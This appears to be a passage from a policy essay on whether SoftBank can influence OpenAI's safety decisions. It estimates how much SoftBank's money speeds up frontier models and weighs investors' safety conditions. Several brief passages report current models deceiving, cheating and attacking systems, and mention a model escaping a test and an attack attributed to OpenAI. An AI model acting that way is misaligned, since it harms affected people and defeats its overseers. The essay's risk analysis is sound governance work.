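SoftBank Group would lose some rights when its preferred shares became common shares, including any vetoes attached to them. Private agreements to give investors information also commonly end when a company lists. But a listed OpenAI would have to publish regular accounts and describe the main risks to its business, which would help every shareholder.

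A listing would also make it much easier for SoftBank Group to sell its shares, though large shareholders usually have to wait about six months afterwards. An unhappy investor could in theory threaten to sell, but SoftBank Group's stake is so large that selling much of it quickly would push down the price of the rest. A few smaller funds selling on principle would lose less and might embarrass OpenAI just as much.

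A stock market listing of OpenAI could give SoftBank Group a reason to avoid learning about dangerous models. Insider trading laws generally forbid shareholders to trade on important information that a company has shared with them in confidence. If OpenAI privately warned SoftBank Group about a serious incident, SoftBank Group might be unable to sell its OpenAI shares until the news became public, perhaps when it needed cash to repay its lenders.

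The Foundation could keep its control after a listing, because the California memorandum ties the Foundation's powers to the Class N shares, not to OpenAI staying private. The Foundation would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that removed its sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive. If they do, new shareholders will have no more power to choose directors than SoftBank Group has today.

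### How Altman came back in November 2023

Investors with no votes on OpenAI's board have defeated it before. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, a major investor, had no board seat and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

The investors could not vote to reinstate Altman, so they made the board's decision too costly to keep:

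1. Microsoft and other investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to reverse the decision. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.
2. On 20 November Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and said it would take other OpenAI staff too.
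3. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.
4. Altman agreed to return within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

The directors always had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but standing by his dismissal would have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff. The episode is strong evidence that formal control of OpenAI can fail when its employees side with someone else.

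Altman's reinstatement is weaker evidence of what an investor could do alone. The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was probably decisive, and many of them had money at stake in the share sale and were loyal to Altman. Microsoft made the threat believable because it had the computers they would need and a licence to OpenAI's technology. SoftBank Group could not make the same offer today, because it has no frontier laboratory and its data centres for OpenAI are not yet running.

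The investors in 2023 also wanted to bring back OpenAI's chief executive rather than make the company safer. An investor who wanted to delay a dangerous model would need support from employees, even if the delay reduced the value of their own shares. Some employees might agree, especially after the Hugging Face attack. But a board under pressure to release a model would have less reason to give in now, because its directors could point to their promise to consider only the mission.

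### Future funding

SoftBank Group has paid everything it agreed to invest in OpenAI, so it can now withhold only new money. OpenAI could have replaced SoftBank much more easily in the February 2026 round, when SoftBank supplied about a quarter of the money, than in the 2025 deal, when it supplied most of it.

OpenAI might still find it hard to refuse another $10 billion from SoftBank Group. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. It is now looking for up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, including the new money. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported that it had secured about $11 billion by early November, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) gave the same figure a month later. It is unclear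 whether SoftBank Group is taking part.

If the round succeeded, the price per share would be roughly 40% above that of the February round, adding more than $40 billion to the paper value of SoftBank Group's stake. If SoftBank Group publicly refused to invest because OpenAI was unsafe, other investors might leave too, and it would have to explain to its own lenders why its second-largest holding was in trouble. A fall in OpenAI's value could also force SoftBank Group to put up cash for its August loan or repay the loan early.

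SoftBank Group may not have much money to offer. Its shares fell by as much as 16.58% on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026), and the fall makes it harder for the company to raise cash. Coatue, an American firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates are leading OpenAI's new funding round, and OpenAI also plans to approach wealthy families. Together they could replace SoftBank Group in a round of this size, though few of them could invest $30 billion at once.

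### Data centre leases

SoftBank Group's subsidiary SB Energy is building data centres for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas. SB Energy could refuse to build more or delay the ones it has promised. It can't switch any off yet, because none of its 8.8 GW of contracted capacity was running on 19 November 2026, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026).

SB Energy needs OpenAI more than OpenAI needs it. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) reported that SB Energy told prospective shareholders it was "substantially dependent on OpenAI". It expects to earn about $439 billion from signed contracts, mostly data centre leases, after spending about $176 billion on construction. If it broke a lease over a safety dispute, it could lose much of this income, owe OpenAI damages and frighten off its lenders.

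OpenAI has been the stronger bargainer so far. SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants as part of a package to secure it as the main tenant in Milam County, Texas, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, and the warrants' value rose by about half in the first six months of 2026. The partnership is non-exclusive, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that advised SoftBank, so OpenAI can rent from other developers.

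OpenAI already does so in Texas and New Mexico, but it could not quickly replace 8 GW in Ohio, since few sites have that much power and land. SB Energy could therefore gain influence after 2028, when OpenAI starts to run models there. But Nvidia may still have more influence than SB Energy, because it can choose whether to extend its guarantee of the lease to the remaining capacity. If Nvidia declines, OpenAI has to find another guarantor.

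### Customers in Japan

SoftBank could stop buying OpenAI's products or stop selling them to Japanese companies. The group planned to spend enough on the products that OpenAI would notice the loss. But SoftBank's staff would lose tools they use every day, and SoftBank Corp. would lose a business it has assigned many salespeople and engineers to.

Without SoftBank, OpenAI could sell in Japan directly from its Tokyo office, through Microsoft, or through another Japanese technology company such as NTT Data. It would lose some sales, especially to customers who trust SoftBank, while it found new partners. Losing those sales is unlikely to change how it trains a model in America.

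SoftBank has more power over how companies in Japan use the models. SB OAI Japan could refuse to connect a new model to a customer's power system until it had seen OpenAI's test results. OpenAI, which co-owns SB OAI Japan, might object, but SoftBank Corp. can at least make this rule for its own network. Refusing would hurt SoftBank far less than breaking off the partnership, and it would protect Japanese customers even if OpenAI changed nothing.

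### Arm's chip designs

Many AI data centres depend on Arm technology. Nvidia's Blackwell systems, for example, often combine Nvidia's AI chips with an Arm-based central processor. But OpenAI gets its chips from Arm's licensees, and Arm could not stop them from supplying OpenAI without adding new terms to their licences, which the licensees would resist.

Arm's dispute with the chip maker Qualcomm illustrates how hard it is to cut off a customer. In October 2024 Arm threatened to cancel Qualcomm's licence. A jury mostly sided with Qualcomm that December, and Arm withdrew the threat soon afterwards. Arm was defending its own contracts in that case, and using licences to influence a laboratory's safety decisions would be harder to justify in court.

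The threat would also be expensive for SoftBank Group, because Arm is its most valuable holding. Chip makers use Arm's designs partly because they expect Arm to treat rivals alike. If they thought Son might cut off their customers, more of them would switch to Intel and AMD processors or to RISC-V, a free alternative. Arm could more safely refuse to design a custom chip for OpenAI, but OpenAI could then ask one of Arm's competitors.

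### Son's access to governments

Son can get meetings that most investors can't, as Stargate's launch at the White House showed. He could stop helping OpenAI win permits, public money or political support.

SoftBank Group would suffer from that as well, since its own subsidiary needs the permits in Ohio. OpenAI would miss Son's help most in Japan, where he has decades of contacts. Elsewhere, Altman can speak to heads of government himself, and Microsoft and Nvidia also have close ties to Washington.

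Son could do more by using his access to governments than by withholding it. He could ask the Japanese and American governments to require every frontier laboratory to test its models for dangerous capabilities. He would not need a vote at OpenAI or a new contract, and OpenAI would not fall behind by following the rule, because its rivals would have to follow it too. A specific request like this would go further than his general appeal in Kyoto, although governments might reasonably wonder whether an investor with so much money in OpenAI was asking for rules that suited the company.

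## Whether SoftBank's money changes frontier risk

SoftBank Group's money has probably brought OpenAI's most capable models forward by between a few days and a few months. That would raise frontier risk slightly, unless the money also funds enough work to offset the increase. The largest uncertainty is how much other investors would have invested if SoftBank Group had stayed out.

The argument that the money raises risk runs as follows:

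1. Other investors would not have supplied all of it.
2. With more money, OpenAI trains more capable models sooner.
3. When those models arrive sooner, people have less time to work out safeguards.
4. SoftBank Group's money therefore raises frontier risk.

### How much other investors would have paid

SoftBank Group supplied $30 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its February 2026 round. If other investors would have replaced 70% of this, or $21 billion, SoftBank Group's net addition would be $9 billion, about 7% of the round. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions and for the 2025 deal, in which SoftBank Group supplied $30 billion of $41 billion.

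| Share that others would have replaced | Net addition | Share of the 2026 round | Share of the 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | 25% | 73% |
| 50% | $15 billion | 12% | 37% |
| 70% | $9 billion | 7% | 22% |
| 90% | $3 billion | 2% | 7% |
| All | $0 | 0% | 0% |

Other investors could plausibly have replaced 70% of SoftBank Group's money in 2026, because they put in $92 billion and would have had to find about 23% more. This is much less plausible for 2025, when the co-investors put in $11 billion and would have had to almost triple that. SoftBank Group's money therefore probably made more difference in 2025.

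The best objection is that OpenAI could have replaced SoftBank Group by selling shares at a lower price. Investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $730 billion and received about 14% of the company. If OpenAI had cut the valuation by a fifth to attract other investors, it would have given up about 17% for the same money. The existing owners would have disliked this, but OpenAI would have had just as much to spend on computing power.

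OpenAI's trouble raising $20 billion in late 2026 shows that investors' money is limited. But OpenAI was seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation by then, so this is weak evidence about what investors would have done at $730 billion.

### Early promises and borrowed money

SoftBank Group may be harder to replace than its share of a funding round suggests, because it commits early. When Son announced Stargate in January 2025, he said the partners would "immediately start deploying $100 billion", according to WBUR (2025). Other companies ended up paying for most of the sites, so a pledge from Son does not guarantee money from SoftBank. But with a firm commitment, OpenAI can sign long-term chip contracts before the cash arrives, and other investors may join a round because a large investor already has.

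If SoftBank Group's $30 billion attracted another $10 billion from investors who would otherwise have stayed out, its net addition to the 2026 round would be $40 billion, or a third of the total. The net addition could also be less than $30 billion, since SoftBank Group may have bought shares that other investors wanted.

SoftBank Group's borrowing also matters because it puts cautious lenders' money into a risky investment. Banks lent the company more than the $10 billion it sought in September 2026, as Stanciuc reports, and its bond sale that month was the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record, according to Constantin's account of the Kyoto speech. The bond buyers expect interest and repayment even if OpenAI disappoints, because SoftBank Group also owns most of Arm. Many of them would never have bought shares in OpenAI, and few other companies would take on so much debt to make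 such an investment.

That makes a replacement rate near 100% unlikely. Somewhere between 50% and 90% seems reasonable for 2026, with a lower range for 2025.

### From money to more capable models

OpenAI spends much of its money on computing power, and its supply roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

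More computing power generally makes a model better at predicting text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors, falls by about 11% with each tenfold increase in computing power, if developers use it efficiently. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Money also pays for experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in the previous year, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models.

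A rough calculation turns money into time. Assume that computing power is proportional to the money raised and triples every year. If SoftBank Group's participation gives OpenAI R times as much money, OpenAI reaches any given amount of computing power earlier by

log R / log 3 years

If others had replaced 70% of SoftBank Group's money, the 2026 round would have raised $113 billion without SoftBank Group, so R is 122/113, or 1.08. This gives 0.07 years, or about 25 days. The result is 94 days with no replacement, 44 days with 50% and 8 days with 90%. For the 2025 deal, 70% replacement gives about 80 days.

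These figures are probably too high. OpenAI also has revenue and can borrow, so its spending would not have fallen in proportion without the round. Some of the money pays for staff and for running existing models for customers. The money also may not increase the total supply of chips for a while. If manufacturers have already sold everything they can make, OpenAI can only get more chips by outbidding other laboratories, which speeds up OpenAI and slows them down.

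SoftBank's data centres add to the total supply of computing power, but the Ohio campus opens only in 2028, and dangerous AI could arrive before then. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet (Amodei, 2026).

Good evidence also suggests that better methods now matter more than bigger budgets. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025, solved 36.7% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a cheaper model trained to reason step by step, solved 87.3%. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, and the evaluation organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than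 between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks much of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Amodei attributes the faster progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

This makes capability depend less on money, but money still matters. Researchers need computing power to find better methods, and AI systems that do research need it to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that work better the more computing power a developer has. A laboratory that can buy more computing power would therefore gain more from the same method.

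### What a few weeks are worth

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time on alignment. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study this behaviour. He argues that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models at the time were too weak to show it.

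A laboratory that raised less money might cut its safety staff first, or release a product early because it needed the revenue. People would then make less use of the extra time that slower development gave them to reduce risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that two extra years would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that every day counts equally. Losing 25 days would then add about 0.17 percentage points to the risk, and losing 94 days about 0.64. Both increases are small next to the 10%, but either is a lot for one investor to add to the risk of a catastrophe that could kill billions of people. If safety research needs decades, or if the extra time would be wasted, the true increase is much smaller.

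### A formal model of an AI race

The calculation so far leaves out OpenAI's competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models what happens when several teams compete to build a powerful AI first.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise, a disaster ruins everyone.

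A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by an amount d. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected value is (1 − e)s. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − d, and its expected value is then about s − d. So the follower overtakes when

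s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without falling behind. At a safety level of d/e, the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e.

When e is 0.6, new funding that adds 0.1 to OpenAI's capability can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on whether OpenAI is ahead or behind. If OpenAI was ahead by 0.3, its lead grows to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33%. If it was behind by 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the chance rises from 50% to 67%.

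The model does not settle which case applies to SoftBank, because the gaps between the real laboratories are small and often change. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, small gaps leave the leader little room for precautions, whichever company it is.

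Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Real races may have more than one winner, and laboratories can change their precautions as they go. Some safety work improves the product, so it doesn't always slow development. The model also omits laws, outside testers and customers who refuse to buy an unsafe product. It is most useful as a warning against assuming that more money for a laboratory always means more risk.

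*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to SoftBank's situation. In its model, developers split their budgets between safety and performance, and one of them may receive a subsidy. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer no longer has to worry about being overtaken. A subsidy also usually helps if it goes to a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but it often makes everyone less safe if that developer is only somewhat more careful.

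SoftBank Group receives shares in return for its money, so only the part that OpenAI could not have raised elsewhere on similar terms resembles a subsidy. That part is far too small to give OpenAI a lead that Google or Anthropic could not close.

### How the money could lower risk

Some of SoftBank Group's money pays for safety work at OpenAI, which needs researchers and computing power to test models, monitor agents and study why they misbehave. A laboratory with more money can also better afford to delay releasing a finished model for a few months.

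OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt that safety gets a fixed share of new money. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share. Outsiders could more easily judge how much goes to safety if laboratories published how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this breakdown as one of three measures of pace.

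The money may have helped less directly, because the OpenAI Foundation's stake becomes more valuable when investors pay more for OpenAI. In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. This commitment could pay for a lot of safety work, depending on how the Foundation divides the money and how soon it spends it.

Another defence is that the money keeps a careful company ahead. Amodei has long used a version of this argument for Anthropic. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also concedes that a company speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

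The argument works for SoftBank only if OpenAI is considerably more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead. The Hugging Face attack counts against that, although Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI may compare better with some other developers. But Son has mostly praised OpenAI for its lead and growth, so he does not seem to have chosen it for being more careful.

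Stronger models also help defenders. SB OAI Japan's patching service, for example, should find more flaws with a better model. But if better models arrive a month sooner, attackers also get them a month sooner, while companies still need just as long to repair their systems. Defenders gain more when they get a model before attackers do, which depends on how OpenAI releases it and hardly at all on how much money it raised.

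### The November 2026 proposals

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest laboratories supported the September calls for a slowdown. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published more specific plans.

Amodei proposed a law with five elements:

- Laboratories would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
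- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each laboratory with roughly the same access as employees.
- A laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

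Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to safety projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

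Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss.

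Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that perplexity does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A laboratory could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable by spending more on that stage.

Critics consider Anthropic's steps too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Even if six more generations of models remain before a critical point, which he considers optimistic, a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 12 weeks.

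The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate the delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

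The six-week pause achieves so little in this model because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. This is another reason to think that 25 days overestimates SoftBank Group's effect in 2026. But with less money, OpenAI would also have had to run fewer experiments, so it would have lost more ground than a laboratory that only postpones one training run.

Binding limits would make SoftBank Group's money matter less. If OpenAI could not cross a capability limit until it could monitor its models well enough, another $10 billion would help it reach the next step sooner only if it spent the money on monitoring. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that laboratories use for AI research. This would have a similar effect, because OpenAI could not use extra money to exceed the cap. Money could speed up development more under a waiting period alone, because a richer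 laboratory could still train a larger model between waits.

SoftBank Group does not appear to have responded publicly to the November proposals. Son had already argued against slowing down in October, including on a podcast by the investment company Blackstone. The host told him that OpenAI itself thought the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Son answered that progress was the solution and that developers had to teach AI agents to be kind, according to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

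Progress does produce some solutions, since researchers can use better models to find security flaws and monitor other models. But Son did not explain why developers would learn to make agents kind before the agents became dangerous, the problem OpenAI's leaders want more time to solve. He also has a financial reason to prefer speed, because a delay would make SoftBank Group's debts harder to carry.

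## Whether investors should be expected to set safety conditions

Under international standards for responsible business, SoftBank Group should use its influence to reduce the risks that OpenAI creates, even though it owns only about 13% of the company. The standards are voluntary, and they leave open whether an investor must make its funding conditional on safety. There is a good case for expecting large investors to ask for inexpensive conditions that outsiders can check. The case for conditions that would delay a profitable model is weaker, because the laboratory might take another investor's money instead.

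### Causing, contributing and being linked

The main standards are the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the guidelines for multinational companies from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes Japan. Both distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. The OECD (2026) applied this distinction to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which counts investors among the suppliers of AI developers.

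| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm and repair any damage |
| Contributing | It produces the harm together with others, or substantially helps or encourages another company to do so | Stop its contribution, help repair the damage and use its influence to reduce the remaining risk |
| Directly linked | A business partner causes a harm connected to the company's operations, products or services | Use its influence over the partner, and try to gain more if it has too little |

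A small stake does not exempt an investor from human rights responsibilities. The UN human rights office advised that buying and holding shares creates a "business relationship" under the Guiding Principles, Manifest reported. Campaigners had asked for the advice after a complaint about the Swiss bank UBS, which held shares in the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision for its clients. According to OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, an investor that has too little influence over a company and cannot gain more should consider ending the relationship.

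SoftBank Group does not cause the harms of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI trains and releases the models. As a shareholder, it is at least directly linked to those harms. Whether it also contributes to them is harder to decide. According to the campaign group BankTrack, the UN office considers that a bank can contribute if its decisions influence a client in a way that makes harm more likely. SoftBank Group supplied most of the money in the 2025 deal, but if that money only brought a dangerous model forward by a few weeks, people could reasonably disagree about whether the contribution was substantial.

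In one of the OECD's examples, a company sells worker-monitoring software, without enough safeguards, to a buyer with a record of illegal union-busting. The seller contributes to the harm, partly because the buyer's record made it foreseeable. The seller does not contribute if a university with no such record misuses the same software. By analogy, SoftBank Group's responsibility grew once the Hugging Face attack became public. It had already signed the contract for its October payment by then, but it could not use that excuse for a new investment.

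What SoftBank Group should do depends on whether it contributes to the harm or is only linked to it. A contributor should stop contributing, which for an investor could mean providing no new money until the laboratory reduces the risk. This is close to setting a safety condition. If SoftBank Group is only linked to the harm, it could start by raising its concerns with OpenAI's managers.

### A harm that has not happened

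The standards cover potential harms as well as actual ones. The OECD defines an AI hazard in its glossary as an event that "could plausibly lead" to harm, which would include a model escaping from a test. Its guidance lists the risk of chemical and biological weapons among high-risk uses of AI, and advises developers to stop work on a system when severe harm is imminent.

But the standards fit frontier risk poorly. Companies are supposed to rank risks by likelihood and severity. An AI catastrophe would rank first on severity, but nobody can measure its likelihood, so an investor could justify ranking it almost anywhere. The OECD expects a developer facing both an unlikely disaster and a likely minor harm to monitor both, then respond to whichever it judges more significant.

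The duty to repair damage would also be of little use after a catastrophe that killed millions of people. A company that contributed to a privacy breach can compensate the victims, but after such a catastrophe most victims would be beyond help and the company might no longer exist. The standards would therefore have to work almost entirely by preventing harm, and a particular investor's contribution is hardest to prove before the harm has happened.

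Governments that follow the OECD guidelines run national contact points, which handle complaints like the one about UBS. Someone could file a similar complaint about SoftBank Group with Japan's contact point, which could offer mediation and publish its findings but could not fine the company or stop a payment.

### What large investors ask about AI

The OECD suggests that investors start by including harms to people in their investment analysis and discussing them with the company. If that fails, investors could vote against directors or sell their shares. SoftBank Group has no known vote on OpenAI's directors, and selling its shares to another investor would not take money away from OpenAI. The OECD's general advice to companies is more useful to SoftBank Group, because it includes writing expectations into contracts and making future business depend on how a partner behaves.

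None of this advice is specific to frontier risk. The OECD avoided limiting its guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the failure to identify AI's many risks "a serious gap". An investor could follow the guidance whether it asked about biological weapons or only about privacy.

In practice, investors' questions mostly concern everyday harms. In a blog post, Thomas Abrams of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, recommends eight topics to raise with companies, including board oversight, human rights, safeguards, and the use of energy and water. None is specifically about dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

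A later PRI post comes closer. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams warn that by the time evidence of an AI risk appears, it may be too late for policy to help. They report that 66% of respondents at a PRI event thought AI had at least as much downside potential as climate change over the next five years. The respondents may have been thinking of job losses or a stock market crash as much as a catastrophe.

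Norway's sovereign wealth fund describes AI risk in terms broad enough to include frontier risk. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho expect AI to bring "severe and uncharted risks" for companies and for the people they affect. But the fund has temporarily given up its strongest sanction. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*, it will not decide to exclude companies on ethical grounds while temporary guidelines are in force. It also buys mostly listed shares, so for now it can influence OpenAI only through shareholders such as Microsoft.

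Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension fund trustee, criticises this focus on everyday harms in Institutional Investor's *AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking*. He argues that investors routinely ask about bias and privacy but rarely about models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. He wants them to ask who outside a company can verify its controls and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a deployment. His article is an opinion piece rather than a survey, but the PRI's list supports his complaint.

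Investors have had some success with easier requests. Since 2022, a coalition has contacted 44 technology companies, focusing on those without public AI principles. The OECD credits it with helping to push 14 more companies to publish some. Publishing principles demands little of a company, however. Sodali & Co's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI* reports that shareholder proposals on AI had not yet succeeded, although they attracted nearly twice as much support as comparable proposals on environmental and social issues.

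### Pressure on SoftBank Group

It is unclear whether any of SoftBank Group's large shareholders, lenders or bond buyers have asked how it deals with frontier risk. A shareholder asked Son in 2024 about ASI's aspirations, but that question concerned a future technology rather than OpenAI's safety practices.

Other shareholders could do little against Son's wishes. Campaigners in Japan usually propose a change to a company's articles of association, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Son holds nearly a third of the shares, so he could block such a change almost alone.

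Lenders have more power because SoftBank Group regularly has to replace old debt. Before renewing the September 2026 bank loan, for example, a bank could ask what SoftBank Group knows about OpenAI's safety tests, or even require it to seek a safety condition in its next OpenAI deal. But a lender mainly wants its money back, and the August loan already protects its lenders against a fall in OpenAI's value, whatever the reason. Bond buyers have less influence than banks because there are many of them and they can usually negotiate only before they buy.

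### The arguments against

Few investors could judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but they don't have to do it themselves. A bank relies on auditors to check a borrower's accounts, and on covenants, which are promises that let it act if the borrower's finances get worse. SoftBank Group could likewise hire specialists, or ask engineers at SB Intuitions for help.

This reply is only half convincing, because Calvello himself points out that there is no equivalent of an audited financial statement for a model's behaviour under stress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that AI companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. An outside reviewer could check whether a laboratory ran the tests it promised, but would find it much harder to certify that a model is safe.

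One objection to expecting investors to set safety conditions is that directors owe duties to shareholders. Calvello answers that frontier risk is also a financial risk, so a prudent investor has to ask about it. This argument works well for cheap conditions. Suppose an outside review lowered by one percentage point the chance of an incident that would halve OpenAI's value. With a stake worth about $110 billion, SoftBank Group would gain about $550 million on average, probably far more than the review would cost.

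The reply is weak when a condition is expensive. If a condition postponed all of OpenAI's future profits by a month, and investors wanted a return of 15% a year, SoftBank Group would lose about $1.4 billion, more than twice what it gained. The benefit to everyone else might be much larger, but it would not appear in SoftBank Group's accounts. SoftBank Group also cannot lose more than it has invested, however much harm a model does.

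Large pension funds have a broader interest in safety. Railpen, which invests for British railway workers, calls itself a "universal owner" because it holds assets across the economy, so a disaster at one company could damage the rest of its portfolio. Similar reasoning encouraged investors to act on climate change, but *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), from the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics, concludes that the idea of investors leading the economy's decarbonisation has "run into fundamental limits".

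**Laboratories would turn to less careful investors.** This objection is serious for an investor acting alone. Other investors could probably have replaced most of SoftBank Group's money in 2026, so OpenAI could have refused a condition that delayed its best model. But it would have had less reason to give up $10 billion to avoid an outside review. The objection also assumes that SoftBank Group is more careful than the investors who would replace it, and nothing in its published terms supports that.

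Governments should set safety rules because they can bind every laboratory and can be voted out. Nobody elected Son to decide which models are safe. This is a strong reason not to make investors the main safeguard, but it matters less if a condition only holds a laboratory to the law or to its own published rules. American media reported in 2026 that the White House was considering a body to test frontier models before wider deployment, according to Chartered Governance Institute's *New report on AI hack raise serious governance questions*. Until such a body exists, investors' contracts could provide some of the missing oversight.

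This reply does not remove the danger that companies could cite private safety conditions as evidence that they do not need a law. An investor could reduce that danger by publicly supporting binding rules, and the OECD lists talking to regulators as one way to use influence.

**Joint conditions may breach competition law.** A laboratory would find it much harder to replace several large investors if they all insisted on the same condition, but those investors would take a legal risk. The OECD says that cooperation on responsible business does not typically break competition law, and that companies can reduce the risk by being open about their cooperation and consulting the authorities.

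Joint safety conditions carry more legal risk in the United States than this suggests. In 2024 Texas and other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings and climate initiatives to make coal companies produce less. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025. Investors who jointly required an outside review would have a fairly good defence, since a review does not limit what a laboratory sells. Investors who agreed to fund only laboratories that delayed their models would have a much weaker one. Joint action is therefore legally riskiest for conditions that are costly to laboratories, which a single investor is least able to obtain.

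### Three conditions an investor could ask for

The objections leave room for modest conditions. An investor in SoftBank Group's position could realistically ask for these:

1. **Outside review.** The investor holds back a fifth of each payment until an independent reviewer confirms that the laboratory has followed a named version of its safety framework since the previous payment.
2. **Incident reports.** The laboratory tells the investor within three days if it suspects that a model has escaped from a test or entered someone else's system without permission. The next payment waits until the investor has received a written explanation.
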